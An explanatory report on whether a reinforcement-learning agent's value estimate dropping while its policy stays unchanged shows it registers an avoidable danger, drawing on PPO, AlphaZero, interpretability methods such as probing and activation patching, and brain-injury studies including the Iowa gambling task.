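# Actor-critic disagreement as evidence that an agent registers a danger it does not act on

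## Actors, critics and how their responses are measured

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act and rewarding the results. Many such agents produce two outputs at each step. The actor, or policy head, assigns a probability to each available action. The critic, or value head, estimates how much reward the agent will collect from that point on. The two outputs usually agree, but when they seem not to, the question is whether the disagreement shows that the agent registers a danger it does not act on.

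A hypothetical agent in a platform game earns one point for reaching a coin at the far end of the level. As it runs to the right, a circular saw comes into view and its value estimate drops from 0.90 to 0.45. The actor still gives "run right" a probability of 0.9, as it did before the saw appeared, and the agent keeps running, although a jump would clear the saw. Something in the network responded to the saw, or at least to something that came into view along with it. Whether the system therefore has the information that a saw is ahead, and fails to use it, depends on what the value estimate and the action probability mean, how training produced them, and how one measures what each responds to.

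### What the two outputs estimate

The state, s, is the situation the agent faces at one time step, though in a video game the network usually receives only an image of the screen. After each action, a, the environment returns a number called the reward, r, which may be zero at most steps. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.99, a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point. The policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s, and the actor is the part of the network that computes it.

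Three more quantities build on these. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give the standard definitions, in which E stands for an average over everything that chance might do:

The value of a state s is the total discounted reward expected when the agent starts in s and draws every action from its current policy π: V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

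The action value is the same forecast with the first action fixed: Q(s,a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where the agent starts in s, takes action a, and draws only the later actions from π.

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). This is the advantage: how much better the action is than the policy's average.

The value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by the policy's own probabilities. Suppose that the agent in the scene can only run or jump, and that its policy runs with probability 0.9 and jumps with probability 0.1. Running on has an action value of 0.40 (a late jump might still save it), and jumping now has 0.90. Then V = 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.45, so running has an advantage of −0.05 and jumping has one of +0.45. The critic outputs only V, which does not indicate which action would be better. A drop in value therefore means poor prospects under the present policy, but does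 not show whether another action could avoid the danger.

### How training shapes them

Actor-critic methods train both outputs on the same experience. A widely used one is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. One round of it goes roughly like this:

1. Several copies of the agent play for a fixed number of steps under the current policy and record the states, actions and rewards.
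2. For each step the algorithm computes a prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state. A positive δ means that things went better than the critic had predicted.
3. It adds to each δ the errors from later steps, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ per step. The sum, Â, is an estimate of the advantage of the action taken.
4. It adjusts the actor so that actions with a positive Â become more probable and actions with a negative Â less so.
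5. It adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between V(s) and a target computed from the rewards and value estimates that followed.
6. After several passes over the batch, it collects new experience with the updated policy.

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the actor's training relies on the critic. At 0, the advantage estimate is based entirely on the next reward and the critic's next prediction. At 1, it is based on the rewards actually received, and the critic supplies only the baseline to subtract. Low settings give steadier estimates but pass the critic's mistakes on to the actor.

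PPO's distinguishing feature is a limit on step 4. Let ρ be an action's new probability divided by its old one. The algorithm maximizes the smaller of ρÂ and clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)Â, where clip keeps ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, making a good action more than 1.2 times as probable as before does not increase this quantity further. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it.

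In a round of training, the running agent jumps about one time in ten. When it does, the value estimate rises from 0.45 back to 0.90, δ is about +0.45 (ignoring discounting), and step 4 makes jumping more probable next time. Training therefore tends to close the kind of gap seen in the scene, provided that the agent meets the situation often enough and sometimes tries the escape. A lasting gap is more likely where the agent rarely met the hazard, or where the situation is out of distribution, meaning different in kind from those in training.

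### One trunk or two

In PPO, the actor and the critic can share layers, called a shared trunk, or use separate networks. Training with a shared trunk requires combining the actor's objective and the critic's error in a single weighted sum. In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) explain that sharing lets each output use features learned from training the other, but optimizing one can interfere with optimizing the other. Their method keeps two networks and periodically trains the actor's network to predict value as well, through an extra head used only for this training.

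Whether the actor and critic share a trunk affects what information each one's trunk carries. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. They measured how much one could infer from each trunk's output. In PPO agents, a separate critic trunk carried 35% more information than a shared trunk about which training level the agent was in, while a separate actor trunk carried 20% less. Compared with the shared trunk, the critic's trunk also carried 48% less information about which action the agent had just taken, and the actor's carried 23% more. With two trunks, the critic can influence the actor only through the advantage estimates during training.

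In the saw example, if the actor and critic share a trunk, many or all of the activations (the numbers that a network's internal units produce for a given input) behind the drop in the critic's value estimate also feed the actor. If the trunks are separate, the drop shows that the critic's network responds to the saw, but it is not evidence that the actor's does. "The agent registers the saw" would then be true only in the weak sense that one of its two networks responds to it.

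### Whether the critic affects what the agent does

In an ordinary actor-critic agent, the critic helps to train the actor, but *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) describes it as "not generally for decision-making". After training, the agent samples its actions from the actor's probabilities, and the critic's value estimate does not affect them. A drop in that estimate from 0.90 to 0.45 therefore cannot make the agent jump.

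*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero uses a single network with a policy head, which outputs move probabilities, and a value head, which estimates the result of the game from a given position. A tree search uses both outputs as it simulates many short continuations. At each branch, the search scores each move by adding an exploration bonus to the average value-head output over the positions it has so far reached through that move, then follows the move with the highest score. The bonus is proportional to the policy head's probability for the move and shrinks as the search visits the move more often. After the search, the program picks its actual move according to the visit counts. Training adjusts the policy head towards those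 counts and the value head towards the final results of games.

In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) use a thought experiment to show how the role of the value estimate differs between agents. If a random function replaces the critic of a trained actor-critic agent, the agent plays the same as before. If one replaces AlphaZero's value head, its play becomes almost random, whereas giving all moves equal probability in place of its policy head only weakens its play somewhat. So when a search-based program makes a move that its value head rates as bad, something has failed between estimate and action, which is not the case for the platform agent, because its critic plays no part in choosing its actions.

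Many language models have no critic. Training on human feedback with PPO includes a value network, which serves as the critic, but group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a standard method, omits it and compares each sampled answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. In *Trust the Critic More*, Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) reintroduce a critic by prompting the model to grade a partial solution on a scale from 0 to 1. If a model has no trained critic of either kind, researchers need some other readout of its internal state to compare what it registers with what it does.

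### Four ways to measure a response

The scene compares two sensitivities. An output's sensitivity is how much it changes when one feature of the input or of the internal activations changes. Four tools are relevant to measuring it.

Attribution divides an output among the features that went into it. The simplest version multiplies each feature's strength by the gradient, which is how steeply the output would rise if that feature grew a little. A more careful version, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline, such as a black screen, to the real input, so that the shares sum to the difference in output between the two. For example, attribution might assign −0.4 of the critic's value estimate to the saw, but almost none of the actor's score for jumping. Attribution is a good first look because it needs no labelled examples and no change to the network.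 But the shares depend on the method and the baseline, and when two features usually appear together, the network may put the weight on either. The raw sizes also can't be compared directly, because the critic's output is in units of reward and the actor's is not.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some fact, such as "saw ahead", from a network's activations. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it to produce its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this mismatch and its reverse in image networks that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the network that represent the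 objects, yet altering those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, altering those parts flipped the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) adds that removing features that both a probe and the model rely on flips the model's output far more often than removing features that only the probe relies on.

The critic of an ordinary actor-critic agent is much like a probe. It reads the trunk's activations, outputs a number and has no effect on behaviour. The main difference is that the critic's training also helped to shape the trunk it shares with the actor. A drop in the critic's value estimate is therefore open to the same objection as a successful probe, because it shows what can be read from the trunk but not what the actor uses.

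Ablation directly tests whether a network uses a component. The researcher sets the component, or a direction of activation, to zero or to its average and looks for what fails. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes this as a test of causal necessity. If removing the saw feature makes the agent hit more saws, the actor was relying on it. If removing it flattens the critic's response but leaves the collision rate unchanged, that is evidence that only the critic was relying on it. Either result can be misleading. A network may detect saws in a second way that takes over when the first is gone, so a component it normally uses can appear unused. Setting activations to zero can also put the network in a condition it never met in training, so the failure may reflect general disruption and have little to do with saws.

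Unlike ablation, which removes information, activation patching inserts information from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and one position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the shift. For the platform agent, the two inputs would be frames that are identical except for the saw. Copying an activation from the frame with the saw into the run without it tests whether that activation is sufficient to produce a response.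 Copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary, a distinction drawn in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024). If the first patch lowers the value estimate but leaves the action probabilities unchanged, the activation carries information about the saw that affects the critic but not the actor.

Patching is probably the strongest of the four tools for this purpose, but the effect it measures for one component also includes interactions with others, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. In a well-studied circuit of the language model GPT-2, components whose importance depends on the state of other components either disappeared from the results or looked more important than they were. An actor that needs two signals before it jumps could therefore seem unresponsive to each of them when a researcher patches them one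 at a time.

### The inference, step by step

The argument from the drop in value to an ignored danger has five premises.

1. The critic responds. Adding the hazard to a situation, with everything else the same, lowers the value estimate.
2. The response concerns the hazard. The estimate falls because the network represents this hazard, and not because of some cue that merely tends to accompany it.
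3. The danger is avoidable. At least one available action would escape it, and so has a clearly higher action value than the action the agent favours.
4. The actor does not respond. Adding the hazard shifts little or no probability towards an escape. For an agent that searches, the test is the move it finally plays.
5. The information is within reach. It is present in activations that feed the actor, or in a value estimate that the search uses.

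Conclusion: the system registers an avoidable danger, and the information goes unused when it chooses what to do.

Premises 1 and 4 together describe what neuropsychologists call a dissociation, in which one performance survives and another fails. They prove little by themselves, because a critic can properly respond to things that call for no change of action. Attribution, ablation and patching can test these two premises, preferably on matched frames with and without the hazard. Testing premise 2 requires more varied frames, some with saws in unusual places and others with a saw's usual surroundings but no saw. Premise 3 depends on the environment as much as on the network, and the direct way to settle it is to force the agent to jump and see what happens.

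No published experiment appears to have established all five premises for a single hazard in a single agent. Premise 5 is the easiest to take for granted. It is plausible if the actor and critic share a trunk, though patching or a probe should still confirm it. If they have separate trunks, a drop in the critic's value estimate is no evidence for it, and the researcher would have to find a representation of the saw in the actor's network as well.

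## What each output should respond to, and why they differ in healthy agents

To choose between running and jumping, an agent only has to compare the two. If both actions are worth 0.90, or both are worth 0.10, neither is preferable, so the right action probabilities are the same in either situation, but the critic should output different values. The actor and the critic should therefore respond to different things even in a healthy agent, and a well-trained agent's value estimate should often drop without any change in its action probabilities.

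### Levels and differences

Adding the same constant, c, to the value of every action in a state doesn't change which action is best. The advantages also stay the same, because V rises by c too. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, calls a policy "advantage-based" if its action probabilities depend only on the differences between a state's action values, and notes that almost all policies used in reinforcement learning qualify. One such policy always takes the action with the highest value. Another, softmax, makes each action's probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), where the temperature τ sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. With two actions, the odds of jumping rather than running are exp((Q(jump) − Q(run))/τ), which depend on the action values only through their difference.

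PPO's actor does not compute action values, but its training has the same property. Suppose that every advantage estimate in a state shifts by b(s), a number that depends on the state but not on the action. The shift's average contribution to the actor's training is

E[∇ log π(a|s) · b(s)] = b(s) · ∇ Σ π(a|s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0,

where ∇ is the rate of change as the network's parameters change, the average is over actions drawn from the policy, and the sum is over all actions. The probabilities always sum to 1, so raising some must lower others. *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses PPO to control an elastic beam, includes this standard result as a lemma. A hazard that lowers the value of every action by 0.50 works like such a b(s). On average it adds nothing to the signal that trains the actor in that state, but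 it moves the critic's target by the full 0.50.

The critic's estimate can change without any change in how the actor should behave. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that a designer can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state, without changing which policies are optimal. Over an episode the added terms cancel except for the initial −Φ(s), so V(s) and every action value in s fall by Φ(s). Suppose that Φ is 0.30 whenever a saw is on the screen and 0 otherwise. An accurate critic's estimate would then be 0.30 lower whenever a saw appeared, even one behind glass, but the optimal policies would stay the same.

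### Two hazards that produce the same pattern

Suppose that on clear ground the platform agent's two actions, running and jumping, are both worth 0.90, and that it runs with probability 0.9. Its value estimate is then 0.90. (The critic is accurate throughout this example.)

The agent comes to a floor that collapses more than half the time, whichever way the agent crosses it. Both action values are now 0.40, so V falls by 0.50. Neither action has an advantage over the other, so the policy rightly stays the same.

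Elsewhere the agent meets a saw deadlier than the one in the earlier example. Running into it has an action value of 0.20, while jumping over it keeps the value at 0.90. If the agent still runs 90% of the time, V = 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.27. If it has learned to jump 99% of the time, V = 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 0.89.

| Situation | Q(run) | Q(jump) | Probability of running | V | Change in V |
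|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ground | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | none |
| Collapsing floor | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| Saw, agent keeps running | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.27 | −0.63 |
| Saw, agent jumps | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 | −0.01 |

At both the collapsing floor and the ignored saw, the value falls and the policy does not change. The size of the fall doesn't distinguish the two cases, since a worse floor that cut both action values to 0.27 would produce the same two outputs as the saw.

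In the last row, the agent handles the saw well. Its policy changes sharply, but its critic's value estimate hardly changes, because a danger that the agent reliably escapes barely reduces its expected return. A flat value estimate therefore doesn't show that the network failed to detect the saw. A researcher who looks for hazards by searching for drops in value will mostly find the ones that the agent cannot or does not escape.

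### Reading the critic at the states each action leads to

A researcher can distinguish the floor from the saw by recovering the action values that V averages together. An action value is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state: Q(s,a) = E[r + γV(s′)]. The researcher can save the game at the moment of choice, force the agent to run in one copy and jump in another, and read the critic's value for each resulting state. Ignoring discounting, both readings are 0.40 at the collapsing floor, while at the saw they are 0.20 for running and 0.90 for jumping. The critic's estimates at the saw imply that jumping is better by 0.70, yet the actor still favours running. The actor and critic therefore disagree about which action is better, which a fall in V alone would not show. A chess study covered later in the report takes readings of this kind.

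In a video game, one step is rarely enough to compare two actions, because the frame after the agent starts to jump looks almost the same as the frame before. The researcher has to let play continue until the two copies of the game have clearly diverged, and run several trials of each action if the game involves chance. Continuing with the agent's own policy estimates Q(s,a) as defined, but if that policy lands badly, even a good jump will look worse than it is.

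A more serious limitation is that the critic receives the later frames only after the action. A reading of 0.20 just after the agent has run on shows that the critic responds when the collision is close, but not that anything in the network indicated, at the moment of choice, that a jump would help. This limitation matters much less in an agent that searches, as AlphaZero does, because it evaluates later states as part of the decision. In an agent that reacts to the current frame, the researcher still has to probe or patch the activations at the moment of choice to look for that information.

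### Why training usually removes the avoidable case

At the collapsing floor, both actions have zero advantage, so training does not push the actor to change, and the pattern of a falling value and a static policy can last indefinitely. At the saw, running has an advantage of −0.07 and jumping has one of +0.63. In a softmax actor with two actions, the average push on the score for jumping is proportional to the probability of jumping times its advantage, here 0.1 × 0.63 = 0.063. As the agent learns to jump more often, V rises back towards 0.90 and the critic stops responding to the saw. If value keeps dropping in a situation that the agent has met many times, and the policy does not change, the drop is therefore more likely to reflect a danger that the agent cannot avoid.

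The mistake can persist if the agent hardly ever tries the safe action. At a jump probability of 0.001, the advantage of jumping is slightly larger, about 0.70, but the average push toward jumping is only 0.0007, ninety times weaker than before. At a probability of zero, there is no push. PPO users commonly add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out, partly to prevent this. The critic's estimate after a jump is also least trustworthy here, because an agent that has never jumped at a saw has never trained its critic on what follows. An estimate of 0.90 would then be an extrapolation, and the researcher should check it by playing the game to its end.

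Stopping training early can also leave the mistake in place, and there is some reason to expect the critic to be ahead of the actor at that point. *DNA* (Aitchison and Sweetser, 2022) measured how noisy the two training signals are. Each update follows a gradient estimated from a limited batch of experience, so it differs from the true gradient by some random error. On three Atari games, at the end of training, the typical error was 220.5 times as long as the true gradient for the policy and 17.5 times as long for the value estimate. With a much less noisy signal, the critic could plausibly learn that saws are harmful before the actor learns to jump over them, although the experiment did not test for such a lag.

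Designers sometimes widen the gap on purpose. *T1* (2026) describes a language-model agent for command-line tasks, trained by PPO with a separate, full-size critic. The main run starts with a critic from a preliminary round of training and sets its learning rate to 15 times the actor's. But an early critic can be very inaccurate. One measure of its accuracy is explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. In trial runs on a 27-billion-parameter model, explained variance was −39 when the critic's learning rate was 10 times the actor's, and reached 0.11 when it was 20 times. A sudden fall in the output of a critic that inaccurate would be weak evidence that the agent had registered a danger.

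The mistake can also first appear after training, when the agent meets something new. A saw of an unfamiliar shape might resemble known hazards enough to lower the value estimate, while the actor behaves as it would on clear ground. This is the most interesting case here, because earlier training could not have corrected the actor. But the critic was not trained on the new saw either, so even a correct estimate may be accidental.

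### A critic that predicts the agent's own mistakes

The critic forecasts reward under the agent's own policy, including its mistakes. This matters in a standard exercise where an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, and it takes a random action 10% of the time. An algorithm called Q-learning estimates values as if the agent will act perfectly from the next step on, so it gives the short path along the edge high values, and the agent sometimes falls off. Another algorithm, Sarsa, estimates values for the way the agent actually behaves, so it gives the edge low values and learns a longer path away from the cliff. The edge is safe for an agent that never acts randomly, so Sarsa's low values there reflect the agent's random steps as much as the cliff.

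PPO's critic resembles Sarsa in this respect. Suppose that the platform agent jumps at a pit 95% of the time but often mistimes the jump, so that jumping is worth 0.60 and running 0.20. Then V = 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.58, which is 0.32 lower than on clear ground. The critic's estimate is right to fall because the agent often executes the jump badly, and the actor is also right to choose jumping because it is still worth more than running.

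When the saw is still ten steps away, it makes no difference whether the agent runs or jumps now, because the outcome depends on what it does at the saw. If it will probably run into the saw, both actions have a value of about 0.27 at this point, so forcing each action and reading the critic gives two equal numbers. By that test, a danger the agent could easily escape looks the same as the collapsing floor. The researcher therefore has to repeat the test at every step up to the saw, or let a more skilful player take over from the saved position. If that player collects the coin, the danger was avoidable, and the critic's estimate was low because the agent was likely to make a mistake later.

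### What trained networks encode

Researchers have found the expected differences in trained networks. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) built a network with two streams, one for the value of the state and one for the advantages, on top of shared layers. It adds the streams to obtain action values, after subtracting the average advantage:

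Q(s,a) = V(s) + (A(s,a) − average of A(s,a′) over all actions a′).

"Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes a network with a value stream, which estimates how good the current state is, and an advantage stream, which estimates how each action compares with the others. The agent is not actor-critic, but the advantage stream alone determines which action has the highest value, so it plays the actor's part. The paper maps how strongly each pixel affected each stream on Enduro, an Atari racing game. The value stream responded to the score display and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage stream responded strongly when a car was immediately in front, but little when the road ahead was clear. A distant car can lower the agent's prospects before there is any reason to steer, so on such a frame the network would appear to register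 a danger without acting on it. The published maps cover only two moments of play, chosen as illustrations.

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of a critic responding to something unrelated to danger. Two levels of Ninja, a platform game in the Procgen set, open with the same layout of agent, bombs and platform but different backgrounds and wall colours. The correct action in both is to move right. A PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, and the only reward is 10 points at the goal. With the discount factor they used, 0.999, the true values of the two openings are about 9.76 and 9.51. The layout doesn't reveal the length of the level, yet an agent trained on 200 levels predicted a higher value for the shorter one, evidently because it had learned to recognise levels by their scenery.

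Such a critic could lower its estimate as a saw comes into view because the wall behind the saw belongs to a long level. The effect also depends on how many levels the agent was trained on. When an agent was trained on 200 levels, its value estimate rose in a nearly straight line during an episode, which requires some indication of how many steps remain. When an agent was trained on 10,000 levels, its estimate did not rise this way.

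Raileanu and Fergus argue that this hurts the actor when the two outputs share a trunk. They trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that, for most games, agents with larger value errors scored better on new levels. That correlation is weak evidence by itself, since training on more levels could cause both. In a more direct test, they gave the actor and critic separate networks and trained the actor's network to also predict either advantages or values. On four games, the agents that predicted advantages did better on new levels. Their final method, which also discourages the actor's network from encoding how far through a level the agent is, scored 163.7 on new levels across all 16 games, on a scale where ordinary PPO scores 100. They say they lack a firm theoretical argument for why predicting advantages helps.

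They also ran a sensitivity test close to the one needed for hazards. They gave each of 1,000 frames ten new backgrounds, changing the picture but not the situation, and measured how much each output changed. The value estimates of PPO agents trained on 200 levels generally shifted more than the advantage estimates of the new agents. The comparison of action probabilities was inconclusive, partly because several of Procgen's actions do the same thing. In Ninja, for instance, two actions move the agent to the right, so shifting probability from one to the other changes nothing in the game. A test of whether an actor responds to a saw should therefore first add together the probabilities of equivalent actions.

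The broadest evidence comes from Garcin and colleagues, who compared shared and separate trunks in PPO, phasic policy gradient (PPG) and a close variant of PPG. On Procgen, they trained each agent on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps. They then sampled 4,096 time steps and estimated the mutual information between the trunk's output and four other quantities: the identity of the level, the discounted reward the agent went on to collect, the action it took between two successive frames, and the trunk's own output at the next step. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero when the two are unrelated.

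In PPO agents with separate trunks, the actor and critic differed in more than their focus on the action and the level, described in the previous section. Compared with a shared trunk, the actor's trunk carried 96% less information about its own next output, and the critic's carried 324% more. The critic's trunk thus follows how a situation develops from one step to the next, while the actor's retains little of this. The actor's trunk extracted 52.3% of the information in the game images about the level's identity, and the critic's extracted 88.4%. For the action just taken, the figures were 99.9% and 85.6%. For future reward they were much closer, at 90.1% and 93.7%.

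That last pair bears on whether the actor has access to what the critic responds to. Training never directly taught the separate actor network to predict reward, yet its trunk contained most of the available information about reward. So even with separate trunks, the actor's network may often contain enough information to tell that things are going badly. The result is an average over many states, and it does not show that the actor's network represents a particular saw or that the policy head uses the information.

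An invented assembly-line example from the same paper shows how far the split could go in principle. The agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each. Accepting a defective part ends the episode. The most compressed representation that allows perfect choices has two states, "accept" and "reject". The most compressed one that allows perfect value predictions has a separate state for every possible value, and the value depends largely on how many parts remain. Neither representation is sufficient for the other task. An agent with only the critic's representation could not tell good parts from bad, so its best policy would be to reject everything.

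The real networks did not fit this description exactly. Specialisation appeared in all three algorithms and in a second set of tasks, in simulated robotics. But in PPG, whose actor network also learns to predict value, the actor's trunk extracted more of the level information after separation (75.5%) than the shared trunk had (70.0%), so the algorithm affects how different the actor and critic become. Separate PPO networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters, so extra capacity does not explain their better scores.

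*TDHook* (2025), a paper on a software tool for interpretability, reports a similar result from a smaller demonstration. In a PPO agent that balances a double pendulum, probes recovered more information about the chosen action from the policy network than from the value network. Probes on the value network still did better than probes on the raw observations, so the difference between the two networks was one of degree.

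### How much disagreement to expect

None of these studies measures how often a healthy agent's value estimate falls sharply while its policy rightly stays the same, but they suggest that it happens often. Separate actors and critics specialised in every algorithm that Garcin and colleagues tested, and critics respond to the length of a level, its scenery and distant cars, none of which has to change the next action. The difference can persist when the actor and critic share a trunk, because the two heads can still weight the same features differently. One should therefore largely expect a critic and an actor to respond to different things, even before examining an agent.

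How much this weakens the evidence depends on how common the innocent cases are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher collects 1,000 moments when the value estimate drops sharply. In 50 of them, the agent is ignoring a danger it could escape. In another 600, the policy also stays the same, but rightly, because the loss is unavoidable, the hazard is still too far away to matter, or the critic is responding to scenery. Of the 650 moments with a drop in value and no change in policy, only 50, or about 8%, are real cases of an ignored danger. Now suppose the researcher forces each action and reads the critic's estimate afterwards, and this test flags 45 of the 50 real cases and 30 of the 600 innocent ones. Then 45 of the 75 flagged moments, or 60%, are real cases.

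The starting proportion will vary with the agent and the setting. Long training on familiar levels removes many of the agent's correctable mistakes but leaves the unavoidable losses, so the 8% should shrink. Unfamiliar levels may contain more ignored dangers, but the critic's readings, which the researcher needs to identify them, are also less reliable there.

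## Brain injuries that separate detecting a danger from avoiding it

Long before anyone trained an actor or a critic, neurologists described people who could point out a danger and still fail to avoid it. Psychologists have argued for decades about what such cases show, and many of their arguments also apply to artificial agents.

### Single and double dissociation

Hans-Lukas Teuber, a psychologist who studied veterans with brain injuries, introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955 for a pair of cases in which one injury impairs one ability and spares another, and a second injury does the reverse. The classic example comes from 19th-century research on language. Paul Broca's patients could understand speech but not produce it, while Carl Wernicke's produced jumbled speech and could not understand others.

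Suppose a clinic runs two tests of hazard perception. In one, people point out the hazards in photographs of a street. In the other, they walk through a simulated street and try to avoid the same hazards. The scores below are invented.

| | Hazards pointed out | Hazards avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy controls | 96% | 94% |
| Patient A | 95% | 45% |
| Patient B | 50% | 92% |

Patient A alone shows only a single dissociation. The scores could mean that the injury destroyed a system for avoiding hazards and left a separate system for detecting them intact, but they also fit a simpler explanation, in which both tests use the same resource and walking safely requires more of it. Suppose the resource is the speed at which a person takes in a scene, and a healthy adult has 100 units. Pointing out hazards in a photograph requires only 30 units because the photograph stays still, while the walk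 requires 70. An injury that leaves 50 units would let the patient pass the photograph test and fail the walk, even though it damaged only one thing.

Patient B does not fit this explanation, because someone who cannot point out hazards has fewer than 30 units and should fail the walk as well. If having more of the resource never lowers either score, different amounts of it cannot explain both patients, so the injuries must have affected at least two different things.

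An easy test can also miss damage to detection. If the hazards in the photographs are so obvious that even exhausted healthy people find nearly all of them, patient A's score of 95% does not show that detection is intact.

### Patients who know which cards are bad

Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets, are the closest human parallel to an agent that registers a danger but does not act on it. One patient, known as EVR, lost this region on both sides of the brain because of a tumour. He matched or outperformed healthy people on tests of memory, attention and social knowledge, but he could no longer plan ahead and tended to choose unsuitable friends and business partners.

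The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues at the University of Iowa proposed the somatic marker hypothesis as an explanation. It holds that when a healthy person considers an option, the brain reactivates the bodily feeling from similar past choices, and this feeling steers the person towards or away from the option. On this view, the damaged region links options to feelings, so patients like EVR can reason about an option without feeling any warning.

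The Iowa gambling task tests this idea. A player receives $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins something, and some also carry a penalty. The player does not know the payoffs:

| Deck | Win per card | Cards with a penalty, out of ten | Total penalties per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 5 | $1,250 | −$250 |
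| B | $100 | 1 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | 5 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | 1 | $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually move to decks C and D. In the first study, 44 healthy people learned to avoid A and B, while six patients kept preferring them. EVR played several times and never learned to avoid them.

Antoine Bechara and three colleagues then tested ten healthy people and six patients in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). They stopped the game after the first 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask the players what they knew and felt about it. They also measured skin conductance in the five seconds before each choice. Skin conductance rises slightly when a person sweats, which makes it a sign of arousal.

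On average, healthy players began to report a hunch about the decks around card 50, and could explain which were bad, and why, around card 80. Before they reported any hunch, their skin conductance already rose more before draws from the bad decks, and they were starting to favour the good ones. The patients' skin conductance rose after wins and losses, so the response itself still worked, but it never rose in anticipation of a bad deck.

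In *The somatic marker hypothesis*, a critical review of this research, Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) report that about 30% of the healthy players never became able to explain the game but played normally, while half of the patients could explain it but still chose badly. Each of these subgroups had only three people. Taken at face value, the results show a double dissociation between being able to explain the game and playing it well.

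### What the healthy players really knew

The evidence from healthy players in that double dissociation depends on how well the experimenters' questions captured what players knew. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, argued that broad questions such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game" miss a lot, because people may not mention a suspicion they still consider tentative or may not recall everything relevant.

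They ran the game with 40 healthy students. Half answered the original questions, and the other half answered a detailed questionnaire at the same points in the game. The second group rated each deck, estimated its average result, its usual win, and the frequency and size of its penalties, and named the deck they would choose if they could use only one. The researchers could then check whether a player's estimates implied the right choice. For example, if a player said that deck B pays $100 a card, with one loss of $1,250 in every ten cards, those estimates implied an average loss of $25 a card.

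The original questions gave much the same pattern as in Iowa. On the questionnaire, most players could already identify a good deck the first time they were asked, after 20 cards. A good deck here means one of the two that had paid that player best so far, since the $100 decks do better early on. Nearly everyone who chose well at a given point could also say which deck was better, and most could give figures that justified their answer. Players identified a good deck more reliably than they chose one.

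This leaves little support for the claim that healthy people play well before they know how, though Maia and McClelland did not rule out unconscious influences. It also removes half of the double dissociation, leaving a single dissociation in three patients that the resource explanation fits fairly well. Saying which decks are bad takes a moment's thought every ten cards, while playing well requires a patient to apply the answer at every draw, despite the temptation of a $100 win.

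Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that the objection missed their main claim, which was about the emotional signal and not players' awareness of the facts. The hypothesis predicts that patients can know which decks are bad and choose them anyway. The researchers also asked why patients who knew this did not show the skin response, if knowledge of the decks causes it.

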